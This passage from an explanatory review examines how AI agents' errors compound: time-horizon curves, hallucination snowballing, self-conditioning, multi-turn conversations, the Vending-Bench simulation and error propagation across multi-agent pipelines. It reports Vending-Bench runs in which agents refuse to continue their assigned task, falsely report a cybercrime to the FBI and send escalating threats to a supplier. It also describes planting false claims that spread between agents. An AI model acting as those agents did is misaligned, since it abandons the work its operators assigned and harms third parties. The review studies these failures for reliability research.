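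Zhao generalises the rule with a number k, which plays the same role for a single task as κ does for the whole curve. The chance that two runs both succeed at length t equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t. When k is 2, the hazard rises within each task, and the equivalent single run is only 1.4 times as long. When k is 0.5, the hazard falls, and the equivalent run is four times as long. A rising hazard makes each task's curve steep, so the tasks have to differ more from one another to produce the same shallow average, and repeated runs of the same task agree more often.

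When the test was applied to METR's public records, none of the 95% intervals that Zhao counts as formal evidence indicated a falling hazard for any model. In the older of METR's two datasets, the intervals for all five leading models indicated a rising hazard. In that dataset, GPT-5's rate of succeeding in both of two runs matched its single-run success rate on tasks only about 23% longer. Under a constant hazard, those tasks would be twice as long.

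Results from the newer dataset are less clear. Nine of ten leading models still showed a rising hazard when Zhao used all pairs of runs. None of the ten did when he kept only tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts, and neither did any of the six he could test using only tasks with estimated lengths. The rising hazard may therefore be partly due to combining the two kinds of task, although Zhao has not identified the cause.

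These findings depend on assumptions that can't be verified from METR's data. One is that runs of the same task are independent. If two runs start together and the same server fault ruins both, their agreement looks like a rising hazard. Zhao addressed this by pairing runs from batches at least an hour apart, and three of five testable models in the newer dataset still showed a rising hazard. However, even these batches can share problems. The findings also assume that task difficulty has the same spread at every length, that decisions to rerun a task don't depend on its results, and that the overall curve has METR's shape.

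The hardest assumption to accept is that a four-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for three more hours. If it doesn't, a k above 1 may only mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. For example, a bug that takes a person twice as long to fix might be more than twice as hard for the agent. Zhao accepts that this explanation fits METR's data as well as compounding errors do. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao reports checking personally. Its negative result is better supported than its evidence for a rising hazard, because the two-group table alone shows that a falling curve doesn't require a falling hazard.

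### Extrapolating to longer tasks

METR's estimates become much less precise as time horizons grow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explains that there are few very long tasks and that the human times for them are more often guesses. The enlarged suite that METR (2026) described in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 were eight hours or longer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that it is hard to put an upper bound on a model that can already solve some of the hardest tasks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the enlarged suite.

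In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a work week long, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

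A longer 50% horizon is weak evidence of high reliability. An imaginary agent might have a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through those two points, gives a 99% horizon of 12 minutes, while a Weibull curve through the same points gives 6 minutes. If the agent instead had a constant half-life of 40 hours, its 99% horizon would be 35 minutes. The two curves differ more in Hamilton's actual fits, where Ord notes that the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the one from METR's curve. Deciding between the curves would require testing on many short tasks with almost no failures. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell them apart at failure rates around 0.01%.

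The cause of the curve's shape matters little for predicting the average success rate on new tasks from the same mix, provided the curve covers their lengths, but it matters a great deal for predicting what happens when one particular job gets longer. Suppose an agent has a 95% success rate at reconciling a small set of accounts, which would take a person 15 minutes, and its owner wants to give it a set that would take a person four hours. A constant hazard predicts 44% success. If the hazard falls during the job, with k at 0.6, the prediction is 76%. If it rises, with k at 2, the agent will almost never finish correctly. The owner can find out which pattern holds by running the same kind of job many times at each of several lengths, which METR's tasks don't allow.

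Applying benchmark results to a different kind of work is riskier still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark extrapolations with internal data from OpenAI and Google and finds that agents handle much shorter tasks in practice. In OpenAI's data, the success rate was 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, which are far shorter than the work week reported for METR's suite.

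## How a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones within one run

Success rates measure how often long runs fail, but not whether one mistake led to the next. To find that out, researchers have to examine the steps within a run, and ideally change what the model has already written and see what it writes next.

A model generates each token to fit the whole context, so a false sentence it has already written influences the next one just as a true sentence would. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains this through associations that models learn between pieces of text. A false premise in the context, or a wrong answer repeated there, strengthens the association with a wrong continuation.

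### Defending a wrong first answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), which tested ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered that it isn't, because 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The researchers call the false factorisation a snowballed hallucination, meaning a false claim that a model makes to support an earlier one and can identify as false when asked separately.

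"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on 1,500 yes-or-no questions, 500 each about prime numbers, US senators, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The prime and flight questions take several steps to work out, but both models nearly always answered before doing any of them. The first token was "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time for GPT-4 and 98% for ChatGPT. The models were therefore guessing, and the explanation that followed had to fit the guess. When a model said a prime number wasn't prime, no true explanation existed, so it had to invent a factor or take back its answer. GPT-4 took back its answer only occasionally.

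GPT-4 answered 17% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 40%. When asked separately about the false claims in their explanations, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%. The accuracy figures are a poor measure of general ability, because all the questions in a set had the same right answer and a model that habitually gave a different one could fail nearly all of them. The rejection figures have a similar weakness, because every factor proposed for a prime is false and a model that tends to answer "No" would reject it without checking. Some replies do show knowledge, though. GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, then said in a new session that he had gone to Bowdoin.

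Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question led the models to reason before answering. They then made no errors on the senator questions, at most 10% on primes and at most 30% on flights. But 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved snowballing, because the first mistake could now occur in the reasoning. In one case ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then chose the one that didn't exist. This choice could be a true cascade under the counterfactual test, since the model might have chosen correctly from an accurate list. The invented factor of 9677, by contrast, is a new false claim that the model made to stay consistent with an old one.

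### The running-sum experiment

Zhang and colleagues looked at mistakes within a single answer. To study longer runs, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one word and must look up the number, add it to the running total and report the new total. If the first two words are "drive" (40) and "alone" (−15), the correct totals are 40 and then 25.

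The researchers first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if its accuracy were below about 95.5% per turn, well short of Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the first turn. When the researchers measured accuracy turn by turn, they found that it fell as the run went on.

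The fall in accuracy came from new mistakes, not from wrong totals being carried forward. A new total counts as correct if the model made the right change to its previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. For example, if the total should be 25 but the model has 35, and the next word is worth 10, then 45 counts as correct.

The new mistakes could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose how many were wrong. When the whole history was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. When a history of the same length contained more errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. This is strong evidence for self-conditioning because the researchers controlled the number of errors and did not just observe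 that errors tend to occur together.

Larger models stayed accurate over longer runs than smaller ones, but they were no more resistant to earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. A history of wrong sums provides a pattern of wrong answers, and larger models are better at continuing patterns.

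### How far reasoning helps

Sinha and colleagues then tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before it answers. Accuracy at turn 100 did not depend on the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps did not have this effect. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained the thinking models to produce the right result instead of the most likely continuation. Another is that the reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the context, so the model works through each turn afresh.

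The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer to earlier answers. A model can ignore those answers in this task because the dictionary and all the words so far are still in the context, so it can add everything up again from the start. An agent that has overwritten a file may be unable to recover the original data. The researchers tested this remedy for self-conditioning only on Qwen3. They found that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 words in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a single turn has no history of earlier answers, so these figures don't show whether those models are immune to self-conditioning.

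Removing old turns from the context also helped. Gemma3 12B could keep going for longer when it saw only the most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the better it did. This works because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns, but an error in that total still carries into later ones. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals was less effective, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

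To see whether something similar happens in more realistic tasks, the researchers read other people's annotations of failed agent runs and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in text), 33% on WebShop (a shopping test), and 20% on GAIA (questions that require tools). I would treat these as rough upper estimates, because an agent that keeps entering bad search terms may be copying its earlier searches or may never have known a better one. The only way to tell is to rerun the agent with a different history.

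### Early assumptions in conversation

In conversation, people often give their requirements a few at a time, and a model that answers too soon has to guess the rest. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this harms performance. They split 600 complete requests into pieces and had a second model play a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems.

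One problem, given to the model in pieces, asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The melting comes in the last piece. A model that answers before it receives that piece will give three hours, but the right answer is five, because 8 of each hour's 20 snowballs melt. Once the model has the last piece, it has to discard its first answer and start again from all the facts.

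Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower when the pieces came one at a time than when the model got the original request. Splitting up the request was not the problem in itself, since models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance. For two of the models, Laban and colleagues also tested whether repeating the user's earlier messages would help. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

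| How the model received the request | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The second and last rows make the most telling comparison because the final message in both contains everything the model needs, but only the last row's context also includes the earlier conversation. Including it lowers GPT-4o's score by 14 points and GPT-4o mini's by 18. The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from wrong early answers and how much from the extra text. Separating the two would require editing the history, as Sinha and colleagues did. But Laban and colleagues found that models often made assumptions early,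 proposed full solutions too soon and then relied on them too heavily.

The models also became much less consistent. A model's best runs on a request were only 16% worse than with a single message, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task, but the result depended heavily on how each conversation went.

Reasoning did not help here. OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of its single-message performance and DeepSeek-R1 kept 61%, much like the other models. Laban and colleagues note that the reasoning models' replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which a model can later confuse with the user's requirements. This may explain the difference from the running-sum task, where old totals are easy to ignore because the original numbers are available. A draft full of plausible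 guesses is harder to separate from the request. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't measure either effect in current models.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation. They argue that the drop comes from a gap between what the user means and what the model understands, not from a lack of ability, and report a method that significantly reduces it. The two accounts can be reconciled, since a misunderstanding can cause the error and the model's reliance on its first draft can then keep it going.

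### A Vending-Bench run, from late delivery to breakdown

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine business for up to 2,000 messages. The agent emails suppliers, orders goods, and instructs a sub-agent that stocks the machine and collects the cash. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. A run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

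Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 in cash and goods at the end of its five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its shortest run went badly wrong after a small misreading. A supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed the goods would be there that morning, though they could arrive later in the day. It told the sub-agent to stock the machine before the goods had arrived, and the sub-agent reported errors. Waiting for the email that announces a delivery, or checking the inventory again later, would have solved the problem.

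The agent also wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It still had more than $470, enough to pay the fee for over 230 days. Around message 190 it started searching for emergency contacts and emailing executives about a "critical system failure". At message 245 it announced that it was closing the business.

The simulation kept charging the daily fee. The agent treated the fee as an unauthorised charge on a closed business, and at message 359 it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. When an automatic message told it to continue its mission, it refused, saying the business was dead. Its later replies included a made-up entry in a federal crime database and a notice that the business was "metaphysically impossible". The agent had not recovered when the run ended at message 1,076.

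Part of this is a cascade in the strict sense, because objecting to further fees would make sense if the business really had closed. But the missing goods don't by themselves explain why the agent treated the business as closed, since it also had to misread the rule about failure. Self-conditioning may explain the long series of refusals, as with the repeated reports of waiting in the Alex Turner run, because the agent kept receiving the same reminder while its context filled with its own increasingly strange replies.

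Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing out the names of tools instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money. It sent daily threats whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at message 245, but at message 1,081 it reread an email and noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to stock the machine. It realized that the goods had arrived, told the sub-agent to stock them, and made some sales.

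There is evidence that context length isn't the sole cause of these failures. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling on average 51 days after reaching that limit. Haiku stopped 24 days before its average date for reaching it. Across nine models, the correlation between the date a model reached the limit and the date it stopped selling was only 0.17. These results aren't evidence against self-conditioning, because the contents of the context can get worse while its length stays the same.

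All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the runs are better evidence of how an agent can break down than of how often current agents do. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a related benchmark, reports that Vending-Bench 2 extends the task to a simulated year and that its Arena version has several agents competing. It also notes that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. A newer model could earn more because it reads delivery dates correctly or because it recovers better after misreading them, and its bank balance wouldn't show which.

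### False notes and lost instructions

Agents on long jobs often produce more text than fits in their context. The harness can drop the oldest messages, as in Vending-Bench, or summarize them, and it can also let the agent keep notes. Each choice affects which errors remain.

Suppose the vending agent writes "order delivered" in its notes on the morning the order is expected. A few days later, the supplier's email has dropped out of the context, so the agent can no longer see that delivery was only expected that day, and it reads the note as established fact. A false goal can do more damage than a false fact, because the agent may plan each day around it. If the note says "get a refund for the missing order", each email the agent writes may be a sensible step towards a refund it shouldn't be seeking.

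A false belief can also persist without notes. In the run that ended with the FBI, the agent repeated that the business was closed so often that the claim would have stayed in the context even if the harness had dropped the first announcement.

Summaries can cause errors by leaving something out. Suppose a user tells an agent to draft replies to forty customers but not to send any without approval. After twelve drafts, the harness condenses the session to "Answering forty customer emails, twelve done." The summary omits the approval requirement, so an agent continuing from it could reasonably send the next reply. Such an omission is especially hard to notice because, unlike a false statement, it contains nothing that later evidence could contradict.

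Keeping the user's instructions word for word would prevent that loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will give them enough weight. Laban and colleagues found that models gave the most weight to the first and last turns of a conversation and tended to neglect the middle ones, even though all of them were still in the context. Repeating every earlier piece of the instructions at each turn recovered only part of the lost performance.

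Keeping a run's full history can also hurt performance. Backlund and Petersson found that GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history. They ran each version only five times and results varied a lot, but the finding fits the running-sum experiment, where models did better when they saw fewer old turns. The safest design is probably to keep the original instructions and the evidence behind important facts, and to discard failed attempts.

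### Drifting from the usual path

Wilson Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for self-reinforcing mistakes in ordinary agent runs, where nobody had edited the history. Lee used data from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as Gmail, Notion and Kubernetes. In 515 of the 2,286 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Comparing those attempts holds the model's ability and the task's difficulty fixed.

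For each task, Lee defines the usual path as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by models from the same family. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with that set, divided by the number of tools that appear in either. If the usual path has four tools and a run uses three of them plus one other, its adherence is 3/5, or 0.6. Successful runs averaged 0.06 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task. Lee associates this difference with a 5.3-point higher chance of success.

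Successful and failed runs were statistically indistinguishable halfway through, and the gap became clear only towards the end. Overall, 18.1% of calls were to tools outside the usual set, but after one such call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Lee concludes that agents fail by drifting gradually, with each departure making another more likely, rather than through one wrong decision early on.

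I don't think the data establish that one unusual tool call causes the next. An unusual tool may simply need several calls in a row. An agent that reads five calendar entries with such a tool makes five unusual calls, and each appears to cause the next. The effect was also nearly as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7), so a large part of it may be harmless. The late gap has other possible explanations. An agent already in trouble may try unusual tools to fix the problem, or give up before it reaches the last of the usual ones.

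The measure also uses only the names of the tools. An agent that reads "15 March" as "15 May" in its first step can call the same tools as a successful run and still get everything after that wrong. Lee's results can therefore rule out an early origin only if it would have shown up early as an unusual choice of tools.

Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-adherence third of runs three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that the restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do, and that following it causes success. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run could cause both adherence and success, and proposes testing this directly by copying a run when drift becomes detectable, letting one copy continue unchanged, and steering the other back to the usual tools.

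## How errors pass between agents and components

In Vending-Bench, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from its delivery mistake because it could reread the supplier's email. When one agent passes a mistake to another, the receiver often can't check it against the original evidence, because the message contains only the sender's conclusion.

### What a handoff leaves out

Suppose one agent reads supplier contracts and a second agent writes purchase orders. In one contract, the first agent finds a unit price of $40 and an amendment that raises it to $48. It can't find a signature on the amendment, decides that the lower price probably still applies, and writes "The unit price is $40."

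The message is useful because it is short, but it leaves out the amendment, the missing signature and the word "probably". The second agent can check its own multiplication, whether $40 is a plausible price, and whether that price matches any other messages, but none of these checks would reveal the amendment. If the amendment was valid, the total for an order of 1,000 units will be $8,000 too low, even though the second agent did its job correctly.

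The second agent could ask for the contract, but it has little reason to, because a guessed price and a verified one look the same when both are stated plainly. Rereading the contract would also defeat the purpose of having a separate agent read it. Some designs don't allow it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a pipeline in which an analyst agent has to calculate from a researcher agent's figures alone.

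A claim can also seem more certain with each handoff. Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, calls it confidence inflation when one stage produces an uncertain answer and the next treats it as settled. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where a pipeline's later stages committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found substantive evidence.

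Even more information gets lost when the evidence is an image. If an agent describes a sales chart as "rising steadily", the next agent can't tell that sales dipped in June. *Visual Multi-Agent System* (Yu et al., 2026) reduced such errors by sending selected visual tokens, the units in which a model encodes an image, along with the messages between agents. Results improved on eight benchmarks, which suggests the missing evidence was part of the problem.

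### Following a false number through four agents

Singh and Pawar's workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 tracks false numbers through a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, and a writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose. A reviewer then checks the text for internal consistency. Each agent after the first sees only the previous agent's output, so only the researcher sees the filings.

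The experimenters ran the pipeline on 140 questions and altered 346 numbers, two or three per question, right after the researcher's step. They shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. In their example, they change costs of $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst then calculates a rise of 8.3%, the writer links it to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the analysis as sound.

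GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims in each agent's output, without access to the filings. It flagged 72.0% of the false numbers after the researcher's step, 60.4% after the analyst's, 53.2% after the writer's and 50.9% after the reviewer's. Singh and Pawar also used a program that compared the numbers with the correct ones. At least one of the two methods flagged 97.7% of the false numbers at the start and 76.3% at the end.

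Singh and Pawar conclude that the other 23.7% survived undetected. Some of these may have disappeared instead, since a number that the writer leaves out also goes undetected. In a later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash agents and no checks, 39% of the false numbers were missing from the final reports. Those reports could still be wrong, because a growth rate calculated from a false number can remain after the number is gone.

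The escape rates come from a version of that later experiment with a gate after each of the first three agents. Each gate was a program that compared numbers with reference values and told the next agent which ones to correct. The published escape rate is the share of all 346 false numbers that a gate didn't flag. However, many of those numbers had already disappeared before the later gates ran. The last column below includes only the numbers still present, assuming the gates flagged no others.

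| Handoff | Still present | Flagged by the gate | Published escape rate | Escape rate among those present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 96.8% | 75.4% | 24.6% | about 22% |
| Analyst to writer | 70.2% | 51.7% | 48.3% | about 26% |
| Writer to reviewer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 89.3% | about 57% |

The last handoff still lets through the largest share, but the published 89.3% greatly overstates how hard the remaining errors were to catch. Across all three gates, 23.1% of false numbers got through, compared with the 10.6% that Singh and Pawar also predict by multiplying the three published rates. More survived than predicted because the gates mostly caught the same numbers. The second and third gates together added only 1.5 percentage points to what the first had caught.

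The gates reduced the share of false numbers that remained in the final reports from 60.7% to 16.2%. A single gate at the end left 58.4%, but no agent came after it to correct the errors it found. The comparison therefore shows that it helps to correct an error before the next agent uses it, but not that errors are impossible to detect at the end.

Singh and Pawar had another evaluator score the reports for internal consistency. Reports from the pipeline with three gates averaged 3.93 out of 5, and those from the pipeline with only a final gate averaged 4.44, although 68.6% of the three-gate reports were free of planted errors, compared with 20.0% of the final-gate reports. Some of the difference in scores is probably noise, since reports with no gate scored 4.16 and a final gate couldn't have improved them. The rest is plausible, because the gates sometimes removed a false number that the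 next agent didn't replace with the right one, and a report with a missing number reads worse than one with a made-up number.

The errors were planted, so the study is strong evidence that agents pass on false numbers and build on them. Its exact rates are less useful for predicting how other systems will behave, because it covers one kind of financial report and fairly large errors, and its gates already had reference values that a deployed system would have to find.

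### Later agents that can revise the answer

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors seemed to shrink along a chain of agents. They arranged GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B in 500 chains and gave them questions from ten fields. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, and wrote an updated answer. In chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, a drop of 36%.

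This is consistent with Singh and Pawar's results, because the agents had a different task. An agent that sees the question can answer it from its own knowledge and treat the earlier answers as suggestions, but an analyst that has only "$71.2 billion" can't recover the true figure through more reasoning.

It is also unclear how many errors the later agents repaired. Factual accuracy fell slightly over the same chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents may have dropped or softened specific claims, which can lower a hallucination score without making the answer more accurate.

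The score combines a language model's judgement with each claim's similarity to the nearest reference fact. Jamshidi and colleagues measure that similarity by converting the claim and the fact into vectors and comparing them. "The company was founded in 1947" and "The company was founded in 1974" would probably produce very similar vectors, so a wrong date could look well supported.

### Errors in retrieval pipelines

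A retrieval pipeline has handoffs even when one model runs every stage. Mishra divides the pipeline into five stages: forming the query, retrieving documents, reasoning about them, using tools, and writing the answer. A cascade can start with a false document, a wrong inference from a correct document, manipulated data, or an uncertain result that the next stage treats as certain.

Mishra offers a proof that checking steps individually misses these cascades, because each later step is coherent with its input. The result follows directly from Mishra's definition of a cascade, but it doesn't apply to a checker that compares each step with the original documents. Mishra's detection system, CHARM, includes such a checker, which could catch a wrong inference as soon as it appears.

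A false document is harder to catch because the later steps may all agree with it. CHARM therefore also compares those steps with a summary of the top three search results. This works only if the other results are right. If a company's website has three pages with the same outdated refund policy, the summary will be outdated too.

Mishra reports that CHARM detected 89.4% of cascades with a false positive rate of 5.3%. If those rates apply to whole runs and one run in twenty contains a cascade, slightly more than half of its alarms would be false. CHARM also reportedly reduced error propagation by 82.1%, compared with 18.5% for detectors that check only the final output. The propagation result is weaker than the detection result because the method counts errors at neighbouring stages as propagation even if they arose separately. Mishra acknowledges that nobody has solved this problem for such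 pipelines. A more direct test would be to plant the first error, as Singh and Pawar did, and compare the run with an unaltered one.

### Error amplification by architecture

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The study covered 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. In an independent team, the agents work separately and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

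The study reports that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures cannot be ratios of task failure rates, because the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks on average, and a team that failed every task would fail less than twice as often.

Kim and colleagues define two amplification factors. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which they estimate from the tokens in the run records and describe as the extra work caused by coordination failures. The middle column below shows the task-level ratio calculated from average failure rates across all six benchmarks, and its range is slightly lower than theirs.

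| Architecture | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) mixes up the two meanings of amplification. It defines amplification as a ratio of failure rates and shows that the ratio for n independent agents can't exceed n. It then cites Kim and colleagues' figure of 17.2, although the teams in their main comparison had at most four agents.

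The trace-level factor is hard to interpret. It is highest for independent teams, whose agents never communicate and in which Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures. The factor also had no significant effect on success once their analysis accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency (p = 0.658).

Their counts of particular errors show more clearly what an orchestrator does. Failures to use information from earlier in the task fell from a baseline of 15.8–25.2% to 8.3% in centralised teams, but remained at 24.1% in independent ones. Numerical errors fell less in centralised teams, from a baseline of 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%, and rose to 26.4% in hybrid teams as rounding errors spread between agents.

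Centralised teams made fewer errors of these kinds, but on average they finished no more tasks than a single agent. In financial analysis, where agents can study filings, news and operations separately, they raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. But on planning tasks based on Minecraft, where each move depends on the one before, they lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%.

In one Minecraft task, a single agent only had to look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, even though every agent could already see the inventory. The extra messages used up part of a fixed budget, so the team's lower success rate on these tasks may not have come from errors passing between agents.

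### How common coordination and verification failures are

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) classifies failures in real runs instead of planting errors. Its Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Cemri et al. developed it by analysing seven multi-agent frameworks on over 200 tasks, with the help of six expert annotators.

In the current version, system design problems, such as repeating steps and disobeying the task's instructions, account for 44.2% of the observed failures. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3% and verification for 23.5%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 36.9% for misalignment and 21.3% for verification, apparently from an earlier version.

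The misalignment share doesn't measure how often errors pass from one agent to another. In the detailed breakdown, which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reproduces, the largest part of this share is agents acting against their own stated reasoning, at 13.2% of all failures. Agents ignored another agent's input in 1.9% of failures and withheld information in 0.8%.

If one agent clearly states a false figure and another uses it correctly, there is no misalignment between them. The error would more naturally count as a verification failure, a category that includes missing or incomplete checks (8.2% of all failures), checks that approved something wrong (9.1%), and runs that stopped too early (6.2%). These labels describe what went wrong in a run but don't identify the agent and step responsible, so they can't show how many failures were cascades.

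### When agents correct errors and when they agree on them

An extra agent can correct an error if it has evidence the first agent lacked, or if it makes different mistakes. Voting among several answers is also useful because their mistakes differ. Agents that read each other's answers can lose this advantage by copying each other's mistakes.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 that ended correctly. In each debate, agents answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. Even among the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of failed debates and only 20% of successful ones, and they held on to a wrong view of the problem in 60% of failed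 debates and 8% of successful ones.

Part of this difference is unavoidable, because agents that never abandon a wrong view during a debate will almost always end with a wrong answer. A comparison of team designs on the same questions is better evidence. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

By contrast, increasing the team from three agents to seven brought no significant improvement. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed correct minority answers more often. Teams built from a single model also had more trouble recovering from errors than mixed teams. Pitre and colleagues suggest this is because their agents share blind spots. All the agents ran on open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and stronger models may handle disagreement better.

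Errors of agreement became more common in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this as repeated exposure. In a simple version, each message that repeats a false claim has a 20% chance of convincing an agent, so three such messages have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). An agent can reasonably be persuaded by three others if each reached the answer separately. But if two copied the third, there is only one piece of evidence, and the messages may not show who copied whom.

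*From Spark to Fire* planted a false claim in the first agent's instructions and tracked how many other agents adopted it. In chains of agents, the claim spread from one agent to the next. An attacker could plant the first error in the same way.

Agents can also give up a correct answer because other agents disagree. *Not Just RLHF*, by Kumarappan and Mujoo, reports that 44–98% of correct answers became wrong, depending on how strong the apparent consensus was and how the prompt presented the other agents' messages. The same happened in base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so that training can't be the original cause. It also found that this training partly reduces the problem.

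In experiments with five open models, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* found that the beliefs of a group of agents could swing back and forth when verification came late. The swings disappeared when the agents gave factual answers grounded in evidence. This fits Pitre and colleagues' finding that access to documents helped much more than adding agents did.

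## Deployed systems in which a small error caused large damage

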